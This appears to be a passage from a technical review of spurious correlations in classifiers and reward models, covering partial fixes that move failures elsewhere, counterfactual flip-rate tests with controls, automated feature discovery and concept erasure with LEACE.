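Just Train Twice (JTT) and environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) try to work without labels by using an early model to guess which examples conflict. JTT trains a first model briefly, assumes that its mistakes are the conflicting examples, and gives them extra weight when training a second model. Both methods depend on what the early model has learned, so it matters when its training stops. After one pass through UrbanCars, the standard network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of balanced validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures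 were between 71% and 72%.

| Method | Passes by the first model | Background gap | Object gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| JTT | 1 | 8.1 | 13.3 |
| JTT | 2 | 23.3 | 5.3 |
| EIIL | 1 | 4.2 | 24.7 |
| EIIL | 2 | 21.5 | 6.8 |

A first model that has mainly learned the background makes its mistakes on images where the background is misleading, so the second model learns to avoid the background and rely on the object. One more pass reverses the result. A developer with no labels for either cue would have no obvious way to tell which flaw remained.

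A gap can also widen without an increase in reliance. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a linear classifier that adds up the evidence from each feature and answers correctly when the total is positive. Suppose the car's body counts for 2, the background for 4 and the object for 3, and each value becomes negative when its feature misleads. A fix then reduces the background's weight to 0.

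| Images | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree with the car | 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Only the background misleads | 2 − 4 + 3 = 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Only the object misleads | 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Both mislead | 2 − 4 − 3 = −5 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

The object keeps its weight of 3, but the classifier now fails on images where only the object points to the wrong answer. Before the fix, the background outweighed the object on those images. In general, removing a feature that points to the right answer makes a group fail exactly when the group's total was positive but no larger than that feature's weight.

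Alavi proves that logistic regression with unlimited data behaves this way when the features are independent given the label, as they are in UrbanCars. Removing one feature doesn't change the other weights. A feature that agrees with the label on a fraction ρ of the training data gets a weight of log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), so the core feature can outweigh one remaining spurious feature only if it agreed with the label more often in training. In a second case, where the remaining features always match the label in training, their weights, including the core feature's, all grow by the same factor, so the model's answers don't change.

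The lowest total in the example rose from −5 to −1. In this model, it always rises when a fix removes another spurious feature, so worst-group accuracy can't fall. This is a reasonable defence of partial fixes, and of worst-group accuracy as a measure of the worst case. But a partial fix can still harm people in a group that used to get right answers and now gets wrong ones.

Alavi's rerun of UrbanCars suggests that lost support can explain some of the widening in real networks. JTT raised the object gap from 10.1 to 16.4 points. But when Alavi swapped only the object in each test image, the share of predictions that changed fell from 18.0% to 13.7%. By this measure the network relied on objects less, even though its failures had moved to images with a misleading object. The gap had a standard deviation of 4.7 points over the three runs, so this is suggestive at best. Still, it means that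 Li and colleagues' gaps are better evidence of where the errors went than of which feature the network relied on.

### Later tests with more features

Newer experiments mostly confirm the pattern, though the size of the effect varies widely. Alavi made a version of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird 95% of the time and a watermark matches it 90% of the time. Alavi then trained networks on images with one or both cues randomised.

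| Cue randomised in training | Only the watermark misleads | Only the background misleads | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | not compared | 93.4% |
| Watermark | not compared | 86.2% | 85.8% |

Each partial fix lowered accuracy by four to six points on the images where the other cue misleads, but raised worst-group accuracy by much more. Randomising both cues brought worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet and could recognise birds well, so it could classify the images with little use of either cue.

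Accuracy fell far more when the core task was hard. In another experiment, a network trained from scratch had to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with four added cues, such as a tint and a border, each of which matched the right answer 95% of the time. Standard training scored 99.2% on ordinary test data and 0% on the worst group. When Alavi randomised one more cue, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points on images where that cue had pointed to the right answer and at least one of the remaining cues pointed to the wrong one.

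Alavi then used eight cues and randomised only four. On images where only the other four could mislead the model, accuracy fell by 42.4 points. Of the 15 such groups of images, accuracy fell significantly in 11 and rose in none. This is evidence against the idea that training a model to ignore some spurious features teaches it to ignore them in general.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) give less direct support in *MiMu*. They trained image networks on pictures with informative backgrounds, watermarks or both. Backgrounds did more harm than watermarks, and networks trained with both did better on altered images than those trained with backgrounds alone. They infer that removing a weak spurious feature could make a model rely more on a stronger one. That would fit their results, but they did not remove one feature and measure the model's reliance on the other.

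### Fixing several features together

Developers can avoid moving the failure elsewhere when they know all the spurious features involved. Li and colleagues do this with a last-layer ensemble, which trains one last layer on unaltered images and another for each type of augmentation, all on top of one shared network. A further classifier estimates which type of augmentation an image most resembles and weights the layers' predictions accordingly. The method needs a way to alter each spurious feature, but no labels showing which images contain it.

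On UrbanCars, the ensemble's gaps were 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 where both mislead. Its ordinary accuracy was 96.7%. On ImageNet, it reduced the fall in accuracy with a watermark from 25.4 to 6.2 points and the gain on cartons from 30 to 10. It also reduced the fall with new textures from 69.4 to 61.0 points and with random backgrounds from 5.2 to 3.8. Ordinary accuracy went from 76.4% to 76.3%.

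The separate layers seem to matter because the augmentations can interfere with one another. A single last layer trained on all of them gained 18 points on cartons and fell by 66.8 points with new textures. Averaging the separate layers, without the classifier that weights them, left the gain on cartons at 36 points. Even in the full ensemble, the layer trained on unaltered images presumably still relies on the watermark. The ensemble avoids the error by giving that layer less weight when it detects an alteration, so a watermark that the classifier failed to detect might bring the error back.

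Alavi trains a single network and avoids relocation by randomising both UrbanCars cues in every training image. The accuracy gaps shrank to 0.5 points for the background and 2.1 for the object, and accuracy on images where both cues mislead was half a point above ordinary accuracy. Swapping the background changed 1.0% of predictions, down from 22.9%, and swapping the object changed 0.3%, down from 18.0%. Because the gap and swap results agree, they are much better evidence that the flaw was removed than either would be alone. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) also reports higher accuracy on conflicting images from a method that treats several cues together.

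Both of the UrbanCars solutions depend on knowing which features to change. Li and colleagues limit their method to known types of spurious feature, and cite a proof that no method can find spurious features without some prior assumption. In Alavi's simple version of the argument, two features always agree in the data, as with the stars and moons. It is then impossible to tell from the data which one is core, and no classifier can be right under both readings once the features disagree.

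One apparent exception is ShortcutProbe, a method that uses no labels for spurious features. It kept all three UrbanCars gaps close to three points in Alavi's tests. But it learns from held-out images, and in UrbanCars someone had already broken the correlations in those images by balancing them for both cues. On one version of Spawrious, a dataset where the held-out images came from the training distribution, ShortcutProbe's worst-group accuracy was 55.1%, the same as standard training.

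Generative models might eventually find and edit unknown features automatically. Alavi had a language model propose possible cues from a network's mistakes and an image editor change them. This raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 20.0% to 72.0%, while exact edits reached 94.1%. Depending on the dataset, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had changed the type of background.

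### The same problem in language models

Moving a failure can also raise scores on new kinds of text. *Think Twice* (2023) found cases where a method meant to reduce a question-answering model's reliance on a biased feature increased that reliance, yet the model did better on most tests from other datasets.

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that has learned from human preferences to score answers. A reward model can itself rely on spurious features, for example by giving longer answers higher scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. They compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, and then with a padded version of the correct one. An older reward model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data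 to remove the preference for length, were instead less likely to choose a correct answer when it was padded. The newer models differ from the older one in other ways too, so curation may not be the whole cause. A test only for a preference for long answers would not have detected the newer models' bias.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports a shift from one bias to another. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, was trained with a reward that subtracted a penalty for each token (piece of text) in the answer. Answers became shorter, as intended. The model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, while its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.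 Part of the increase in confidence might come from brevity itself, since hedging takes words.

The paper also explains why the usual checks would miss this. A common fix estimates, on a fixed collection of answers, how much the reward *R* rises with length, and subtracts that amount:

*R*′ = *R* − *g* × length

On the same collection, the corrected reward *R*′ no longer has a linear dependence on length, and it depends on every other measured feature exactly as before. But training then pushes the language model towards answers that *R*′ scores highly, and these can differ greatly from the answers in the collection. A preference for confident wording that did little harm in the collection may do much more harm in the new answers.

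Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the fixed collection can reliably distinguish a fix that worked from one that moved the bias or overcorrected, even if the score uses the true quality of every answer. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. They recommend measuring several biases at once, together with correctness, on answers the model writes after training. They surveyed 30 published fixes and found that none had enough reported evidence to show that a bias had gone instead of moving.

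## Tests that change only the suspected feature

Counterfactual tests measure reliance more directly, by changing only the suspected feature, as Alavi did by swapping the object beside each car in UrbanCars. There are two common ways to summarise the results from *n* pairs of an input *x* and its edited copy *x*′:

flip rate = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*f*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *f*(*x*ᵢ′)]

mean shift = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*(*x*ᵢ′) − *p*(*x*ᵢ))

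The bracket in the first formula equals 1 if the model gives the two copies different answers and 0 if it doesn't. In the second, *p* is the probability the model assigns to one chosen label, such as "waterbird". Neither formula uses the right answer, so the test images don't need labels, but someone has to check that the edit didn't change the right answer.

In the two-route model, the flip rate is exactly *w*. Swapping water for land changes the answer on the fraction *w* of inputs where the classifier follows the background, and has no effect on the rest. Core skill doesn't affect the flip rate, because a classifier that misjudges the bird misjudges it in both copies. The classifier with *w* = 0.5 has a flip rate of 50% whether it recognises 80% or 95% of the birds. Differences in difficulty between groups can distort the group gap but not the flip rate, because every bird appears on both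 backgrounds.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, selected training images so that every enlarged heart came from one X-ray view and every normal chest from another. Their network was right on 98.2% of the test images that kept this association and on 39.6% of those that broke it. But the two sets showed different patients, who may have differed in other ways. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes a paired test, in which an image generator changes the view of the same X-ray and the researchers count how often a network's prediction about fluid around the lungs changes. The test revealed shortcut learning that accuracy did not.

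The flip rate is less informative when a network blends its features. In the earlier example of blending, the flip rate equals the group gap, so a fix that only improved how accurately the network detects the bird could cut it from 48% to 2%. Measuring the change in score would show that the network still relies on the background, because swapping the background always moves the score by 2. For a model that outputs probabilities, the usual score is the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The change in probability is a weaker check, because probabilities close to 0 or 1 move very little even when the log-odds move a lot.

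### Earlier tests that edited the core feature

Language researchers popularised this kind of editing around 2020, but they mostly edited the core feature. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set as a sample of inputs close to an original, each with its own correct label. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every one right. Experts usually write these inputs so that a small edit changes the correct answer, and the model must change its answer to match. A counterfactual test on a spurious feature instead requires the answer to stay the same. A model that responds to the core feature, but also to several things it should ignore, could pass the first test and fail the second.

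*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) uses such edits for training as well as testing. One of its tasks is natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In a standard dataset, a model that saw only the hypothesis could still get 69% right. People then revised one sentence of each pair to change the right answer, so the unrevised sentence appeared with more than one label. After training on the original and revised pairs together, the hypothesis-only model scored 44%.

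Training on a mixture of original and revised pairs lowered accuracy on original test pairs but raised it on revised ones. A model trained on 8,300 original pairs scored 77.8% on original test pairs and 55.4% on revised ones. A model trained on the same number of pairs, but with both kinds included, scored 73.5% and 67.1%. A developer who looked only at the original test set would have preferred the first model.

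Editing the core feature can also teach a model too little. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses tasks that have several core features when editors change only some of them. The unchanged features then appear with both the old label and the new one, so they look useless in the edited pairs even though they are valid clues.

### A planted marker and a matched control

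Zhang and colleagues also used a counterfactual test to measure a fix, with controls that most such studies lack. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and continued training it with a faint 4 × 4-pixel marker in the corner of every automobile image. They then added the marker to 9,000 test images from the other classes. This changed 33.5% of the network's predictions, compared with 1.2% for the same network before this extra training. After the extra training, the network also recognised only 48.3% of automobiles without the marker.

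To repair the network, the researchers trained it further on a small number of counterexamples. About half were images of other things with the marker added and their true labels kept, and the rest were automobiles without the marker. The matched control used the same images and labels but no markers. A second control used a random sample of ordinary images. The table shows how much each treatment lowered the flip rate, in percentage points.

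| Added images | Relevant counterexamples | Same images without markers | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| 50 | 23.4 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| 200 | 27.7 | 7.8 | 8.1 |

The matched control isolates the effect of seeing the marker on the wrong kind of object. With 50 images, the comparison the researchers had chosen in advance, that effect accounted for 14.6 points of the reduction. The other 8.7 points came from further training on ordinary data. Adding more unmarked images did not increase this part, so it probably came from the retraining as a whole, which also replayed 5,000 ordinary images in each pass. Without the control, a developer would have credited the counterexamples with the whole reduction.

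Accuracy on automobiles rose from 48.3% to 80.5% with the relevant counterexamples, but the repair was incomplete. The flip rate was still about 10.1%, more than eight times that of the clean network. The researchers report the accuracy gain only for the relevant counterexamples. Both treatments included the same unmarked automobiles, which might have restored much of the accuracy on their own, so we can't tell how much of the 32-point gain came from breaking the link between the marker and the label.

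Zhang and colleagues also applied the same updates to the clean network, whose flip rate stayed near 1%. Its overall accuracy did not fall by more than one point in any run. They stress that they already knew about the marker because they had planted it, so the experiment tests repair, not discovery.

### Finding features automatically and editing them out

Real datasets don't come with a list of planted markers. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for text classifiers, using GPT-4o to propose and edit features and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, to check the edits. The procedure has five steps:

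1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that correlate with a label, provided that the correlation appears again in a separate part of the data.
3. A screening test looks at examples where the pattern is present but the right answer is not the label it usually goes with. It keeps the pattern if the classifier predicts that label unusually often.
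4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B works out the right answer to the new text without seeing the original label.
5. The researchers measure how far the probability of the associated label falls. They count the pattern as exploited if the average fall is more than three points and statistically significant.

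On MNLI, a large inference dataset, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and the statistical steps reduced them to ten. BERT, an older language model, exploited nine of the ten, and RoBERTa, a better-trained successor, exploited six. The table gives five of these patterns. The odds ratio is how many times higher the odds of the label are when the pattern is present.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average shift, in points | Pairs | Exploited by |
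|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Both |
| "And" or "but" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | Neither |

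Both models learned from the same data and saw the same edits, so the difference between them is useful evidence that correlation in the data does not determine reliance. The last row is weaker evidence. Ravuru and Srivastava use it to show that a very strong correlation need not lead to reliance, but the average shift was larger than for the pattern in the row above, which BERT was counted as exploiting. The main difference was that the last row had only 27 pairs. With so few, the test had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the model may well exploit the pattern.

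On two sets of film reviews, the procedure found patterns such as the presence of "excellent" or "terrible". Thirteen of these appeared often enough to test, and BERT exploited none of them, with average shifts under one point. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to detect. BERT may still use these words, since the rewritten review had to express the same sentiment in some other way, and a classifier that detects sentiment well should give it the same answer.

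### Fixes ranked by reliance and by accuracy

The same edited pairs can show whether a fix worked. Ravuru and Srivastava kept these pairs out of training and measured how much three main fixes reduced BERT's average shift. One fix is a version of DFR that retrains the whole network instead of only the last layer. Product of experts trains a small model on the spurious patterns alone and gives less weight to the examples that this model can predict. HANS is a test set for detecting models that treat shared words as a sign of entailment.

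| Method | Reduction in average shift | Worst-group accuracy on MNLI | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 62.1% | 52.4% |
| DFR, last layer only | 62.3% | 37.9% | no gain |
| DFR, whole network | 61.9% | 68.6% | 56.8% |
| Product of experts | 51.7% | 71.3% | 63.8% |

The two versions of DFR reduced measured reliance by almost the same amount, but their worst-group accuracies differ by more than 30 points. Plain DFR had the largest reduction in reliance and the lowest worst-group accuracy, and it also lost 3.4 points of ordinary accuracy. It may have damaged the network's use of the core features as well as the spurious ones. A model that always gave every label a probability of one third would show no shift when the suspected feature changed, so a smaller shift is an improvement only if the model can still do the task.

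Product of experts had the best accuracy but the smallest average reduction in reliance. That difference may be due to chance, because the method's reduction had a standard deviation of 22.8 points over three runs. The measures also cover different patterns. HANS tests for word overlap, the worst group depends on negation, and the reduction in reliance is an average over all the patterns that BERT exploited. A method could therefore do very well against word overlap and less well against other patterns.

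On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, six of the ten patterns contained identity terms, such as the names of religions. Ravuru and Srivastava compared product of experts using these patterns with the same method using patterns from three simpler searches. For all eight identity groups, their version was more accurate on non-toxic comments, by up to 6.1 points, but less accurate on toxic comments, by up to 5.9 points. Its average accuracy over the 16 groups of comments was 77.6%, compared with 77.7% for standard training.

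Their explanation is that the method weakened the link between identity terms and toxicity more than the simpler searches did. This would lead to fewer false positives on harmless comments that mention an identity, and more false negatives on attacks against people with that identity. But a classifier that had become less likely to call any comment toxic would show the same pattern. Changing only the identity term in each comment would help separate these explanations, because if the classifier had only become less likely to call comments toxic, the edit would change its log-odds as much as before.

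### Editing the feature when the model is in use

Counterfactual edits can also be used as the fix. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) make one copy of each input for every value of the spurious feature and average the model's predictions over the copies, without changing the model. In one task, a language model grades a solution to a maths problem after reading a sentence in which the user calls the solution correct, calls it incorrect or is unsure. In the other, the model decides from a short biography whether the person is an attorney or a paralegal, and the spurious feature is gender.

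The researchers fine-tuned six language models on data with a strong spurious correlation. In the biographies, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. They then tested the models on data where the correlation was the same, absent or reversed. The table gives the average AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and below 0.5 when the model mostly ranks examples in the wrong order.

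| Test data | Maths, no edits | Maths, averaged | Biographies, no edits | Biographies, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same correlation as in training | 0.961 | 0.700 | 0.988 | 0.912 |
| No correlation | 0.563 | 0.700 | 0.747 | 0.913 |
| Reversed correlation | 0.062 | 0.700 | 0.271 | 0.913 |

This example shows clearly that a fix can work and still lower the held-out score. The weights are the same in both columns for each task, so the fix can't have changed what the models learned about maths or legal work. On data like the training data, averaging lowered the AUC for maths by 0.26.

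The maths results are identical in every row because replacing the user's sentence removes the original opinion completely. Editing gender out of a biography is harder, and the scores there vary slightly with the original text. In both cases, the underlying model still relies on the spurious feature. Anyone who used it without the averaging step would get the old behaviour back, so the averaging only suppresses the flaw unless it is a permanent part of the system.

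Matton and colleagues also derive how large the shift should be. They assume that the core and spurious features are independent once the label is known, and that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data. Its log-odds for label 1 are then the sum of a term for the core content and a term for the value *s* of the spurious feature:

λ(*s*) = log[*P*(*s* | label 1) / *P*(*s* | label 0)]

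When two copies of a text differ only in the suspected feature, the core term cancels, and their log-odds differ by the difference between two values of λ. For the biographies, with "paralegal" as label 1, λ is log(0.95/0.05) for women and log(0.05/0.95) for men. Editing a biography to describe a woman instead of a man therefore adds about 5.9 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of "paralegal" by 361.

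Even a shift that large may not change the model's answer. Suppose the job description alone would give a 1% chance that the person is a paralegal. The model would put the chance at 0.05% for a man and 16% for a woman, and answer "attorney" both times. In a flip rate, this pair would count as evidence that the model doesn't rely on gender. But the difference would matter if an employer used the probabilities to rank candidates.

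### How an edit can mislead

A counterfactual test assumes that the edit changes the suspected feature completely and changes nothing else, which is hard to achieve. A human reviewer checked 100 of the edits that Ravuru and Srivastava had accepted and found that 98 removed the pattern and 94 left the right answer unchanged. For the inference task, only 45 of 50 edits left the answer unchanged on a strict reading, though all five failures were borderline.

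Five failures in 50 could matter a great deal, because the typical failure turned an entailment or a contradiction into a neutral pair, which should lower the probability of the original label. If this happened in 10% of pairs, even a perfect classifier could show an average shift of up to 10 points, and most of the shifts in the table of patterns are between 7 and 15. On the same edited texts, RoBERTa showed no significant shift for three patterns that BERT exploited, so bad edits can't easily explain BERT's result for those three. RoBERTa's results provide no such evidence for the six patterns that both models exploited.

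Incomplete edits can cause the opposite error, making a model seem less reliant on the feature than it is. In one pair, the original hypothesis was that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, because no one knows the style. In GPT-4o's version, the temples still "cannot" take that form, because the style is unknown. The code accepted this as having no negation because its word list includes "can't" but not "cannot". A model that relies on negation would probably respond to both versions the same way. *iFlip* (2026) reports similar problems with other automatic editors, which often changed only some of the mentions of a person or thing, or made changes that did not fit the context.

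Editors also tend to remove several features at once. When a comment contained both an insult and a religious term, GPT-4o tried to remove both, so the 43-point shift that Ravuru and Srivastava measured for religious terms may come partly from removing insults. They say their shifts are upper bounds on what each feature contributes. When they removed one pattern at a time, BERT's reliance on interjections was no longer statistically significant.

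But editing one feature at a time can hide a classifier's reliance on it when another feature supports the same answer. In the previous section's example of a classifier that adds up evidence, take an image where the car, the background and the object all agree. Reversing only the background or only the object leaves the total positive, so the answer changes only when both are reversed. Testing the two separately would give a flip rate of zero on such images, even though together they outweigh the car. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in image classifiers. When a classifier relies on two features about equally, editing one of them flips the answer only about half the time. Either measuring the change in score or editing features together as well as separately would reveal the hidden reliance.

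Some edits produce inputs unlike anything the model was trained on. The same paper compares several ways of editing photographs of faces and finds that one of them reliably changes a hair-colour classifier's prediction, but often by adding masks and textures that don't look like part of a face. Such a change may only show that strange images confuse the classifier. For the biographies, Matton and colleagues had a second language model judge each rewrite, and they discarded any whose length had changed too much or whose remaining gender markers did not match the intended gender.

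Averages can hide effects that point in opposite directions. Suppose changing a woman's name to a man's raises a model's rating of applicants by 20 points for engineering jobs and lowers it by 20 points for nursing jobs. With equal numbers of engineering and nursing applicants, the mean shift is zero although every rating moved. The rule that Ravuru and Srivastava use could miss such a pattern because it requires the average probability to fall. Averaging the sizes of the shifts, ignoring their signs, would reveal the effect, but random variation also raises this average, so it needs a baseline.

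Training on edited examples can make the test unreliable, because the model may learn to recognise the editing tool's work. For this reason, *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* uses one image generator to make the training images and a different one to make the test images. If the same generator made both sets, a network could appear robust only because it had learned to fit that generator's edits.

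A counterfactual test also covers only the features that someone thought to edit. In the earlier example where a fix moved reliance from feature A to feature B, the flip rate for A would fall from 40% to zero while the flip rate for B rose from 10% to 50%. Automatic searches for features reduce this problem but don't solve it. Ravuru and Srivastava's search can find only patterns that fit in a line of code, which excludes features such as topic or writing style. On CivilComments, it recovered six of the eight identities in the dataset's labels but missed "male" and "female".

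### Controls and the number of pairs

Since edits are imperfect, a flip rate means little without a negative control, which shows how often answers change for other reasons. The control can be a pair in which nothing relevant has changed, or a model that has had no chance to learn the feature. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tests whether language models change their decisions about people when a name or another irrelevant detail changes. In 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, the decision changed about 5% of the time, so a flip rate of 6% for names would be weak evidence of bias. The clean network in the CIFAR-10 experiment was also a negative control, and its flip rate was 1.2%.

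A positive control is a model that is known to rely on the feature, and the test should detect that reliance. In preliminary runs, Zhang and colleagues planted markers of three strengths and found that the flip rate exceeded the clean network's by 12.7, 32.7 and 41.8 points, so the test responds to the flaw. Developers checking a fix can usually use the model from before the fix as a positive control and run the same pairs through it. If its predictions don't flip either, the edits are probably too weak to show anything about the new model.

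Even zero flips leaves some uncertainty. If the true flip rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no flips in *n* independent pairs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The largest *q* that is still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *q* ≈ 3/*n*

If a test finds no flips in n pairs, the 95% upper limit on the true flip rate is about 3/n, because −log(0.05) is 2.996. Zero flips in 100 pairs is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and a developer who wants to rule out rates above 0.1% needs about 3,000 pairs with no flips. The limit applies only to the kinds of input and edit in the sample, so a test on 3,000 birds moved from lakes to forests doesn't measure the flip rate for birds in car parks.

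The pairs also have to be independent, which rules out counting several edits of the same original separately. For the pattern with "always" and "never", Ravuru and Srivastava had 55 accepted edits but only 27 originals, so they counted 27 pairs. Zero flips in 27 pairs would be compatible with a true flip rate of about 11%.

When the negative control also has flips, the developer has to compare two rates, which takes many more pairs. With 300 pairs of each kind and flip rates of 5% and 6%, the one-point difference has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Making that difference twice its standard error would take roughly 4,000 pairs of each kind.

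## Interventions inside the model and explanations of its decisions

Counterfactual tests need edited inputs, but some features, such as a patient's sex in an X-ray, are hard to change without changing others. Developers with access to a model's weights can instead examine or change its activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing an answer.

A feature can be present in the activations without affecting the answer. Take a bird classifier whose last layer computes

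score = 3 × (evidence for a waterbird) + 0 × (evidence for water)

The second number reveals the background, but the classifier doesn't use it. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict a feature from another model's activations, would identify the background perfectly. An internal intervention, in which researchers overwrite the second number and run the rest of the model as usual, would leave every answer unchanged. The probe's success would show only that the information is present, so researchers need the intervention to test whether the model uses it.

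Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, show how far the two can differ in trained networks. They trained one set of networks on data in which the person's sex or gender almost always matched the label, and another set on balanced or nearly balanced data. The tasks were recognising blond hair in CelebA, fluid around the lungs in CheXpert, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans from the ADNI collection. They also trained probes to predict sex or gender from each network's last layer of features.

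| Data and network | Probe AUC, skewed training | Probe AUC, balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet50 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| CelebA, InceptionV3 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| CheXpert, ResNet50 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| CheXpert, InceptionV3 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
| ADNI, ResNet50 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

On CelebA, balancing the training data greatly improved accuracy on the worst group but hardly changed how well a probe could detect gender. A developer who used the probe's score to measure the model's reliance on gender would have concluded that the fix did almost nothing. InceptionV3 on chest X-rays is an exception, which shows that a feature sometimes does become harder to detect when the model relies on it less.

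Probes can also miss information that affects a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed the answer, although a probe recovered little about the count from them. In the last layer, a probe could recover the count from the activations at those positions, but replacing them did not affect the answer.

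Probes need controls even when they are used only to test whether information is present in a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a probe for a word's part of speech may instead be detecting how common the word is, and that a powerful enough probe can exploit noise. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a common control, in which researchers give each word a random label and subtract the probe's accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real ones.

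Still, a probe can detect a spurious feature even in a model that passes every behavioural test. Later retraining could make the model rely on that feature again, as it could after DFR.

### Erasing a feature from the activations

One way to test use is to delete the feature from the activations and see what changes. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give an exact method for deleting whatever a linear probe could detect. LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure. For an activation *a* with mean μ, it computes

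*r*(*a*) = *a* − *W*⁺*PW*(*a* − μ)

*W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. *P* keeps only the part that correlates with the feature, *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result. For a feature with two values, this removes a single direction. Among all linear edits that achieve the guarantee, this one changes the activations least in average squared distance.

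The guarantee is that no linear predictor of the feature can have a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, including those researchers normally use to train probes. It holds if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the feature. Equal averages are sufficient because, with a convex loss, a predictor's average loss on a class is at least the loss at its average prediction for that class. A linear predictor's average prediction is its prediction at the average activation. If all the classes have the same average activation, that prediction is the same for every class, so the predictor can't do better than the best constant guess.

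Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time, to find where the model depends on it when filling in missing words. The erasure had little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. Linear probes detect parts of speech best in earlier layers, so relying on probe accuracy would have suggested the wrong layers.

Erasing a feature can also damage other information, which would make the feature look more important than it is. The researchers therefore compared LEACE with erasing the same number of random directions, and with an older method called SAL. They erased information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model, and measured how badly it then predicted text.

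| Erased from every layer | Prediction loss, in bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 |
| Random directions | 0.69 |
| Parts of speech, with LEACE | 1.73 |
| Parts of speech, with SAL | 3.24 |

The random control shows that the model depends on something in the erased directions. But a researcher who had used only SAL would have greatly overestimated the effect. The loss with SAL is worse than the 2.90 a model would get from word frequencies alone.

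### Routes that survive linear erasure

A network can still recover a feature after LEACE because its layers are not linear. Imagine an activation that is always 0 for land backgrounds, and is 1 or −1 equally often for water. Both averages are 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove. But many networks use ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, and two such units are enough to recover the background:

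max(0, *a*) + max(0, −*a*) = |*a*|

This sum is 0 for land and 1 for water, so the next layer can read the background linearly.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found in experiments on Waterbirds that LEACE can leave information about an erased feature in the variances and covariances of the activations. A quadratic probe, which uses the activations' squares and products, can recover it. A linear layer can't compute squares or products, so erasing a feature just before a linear last layer is much safer than erasing it earlier in the network. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proposes a nonlinear erasure method and notes that earlier ones give only limited guarantees.

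Even a linear classifier can regain some of the bias. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. They measured the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier correctly predicted a person's profession.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
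| Before erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After erasure | 77.3% | 0.084 |
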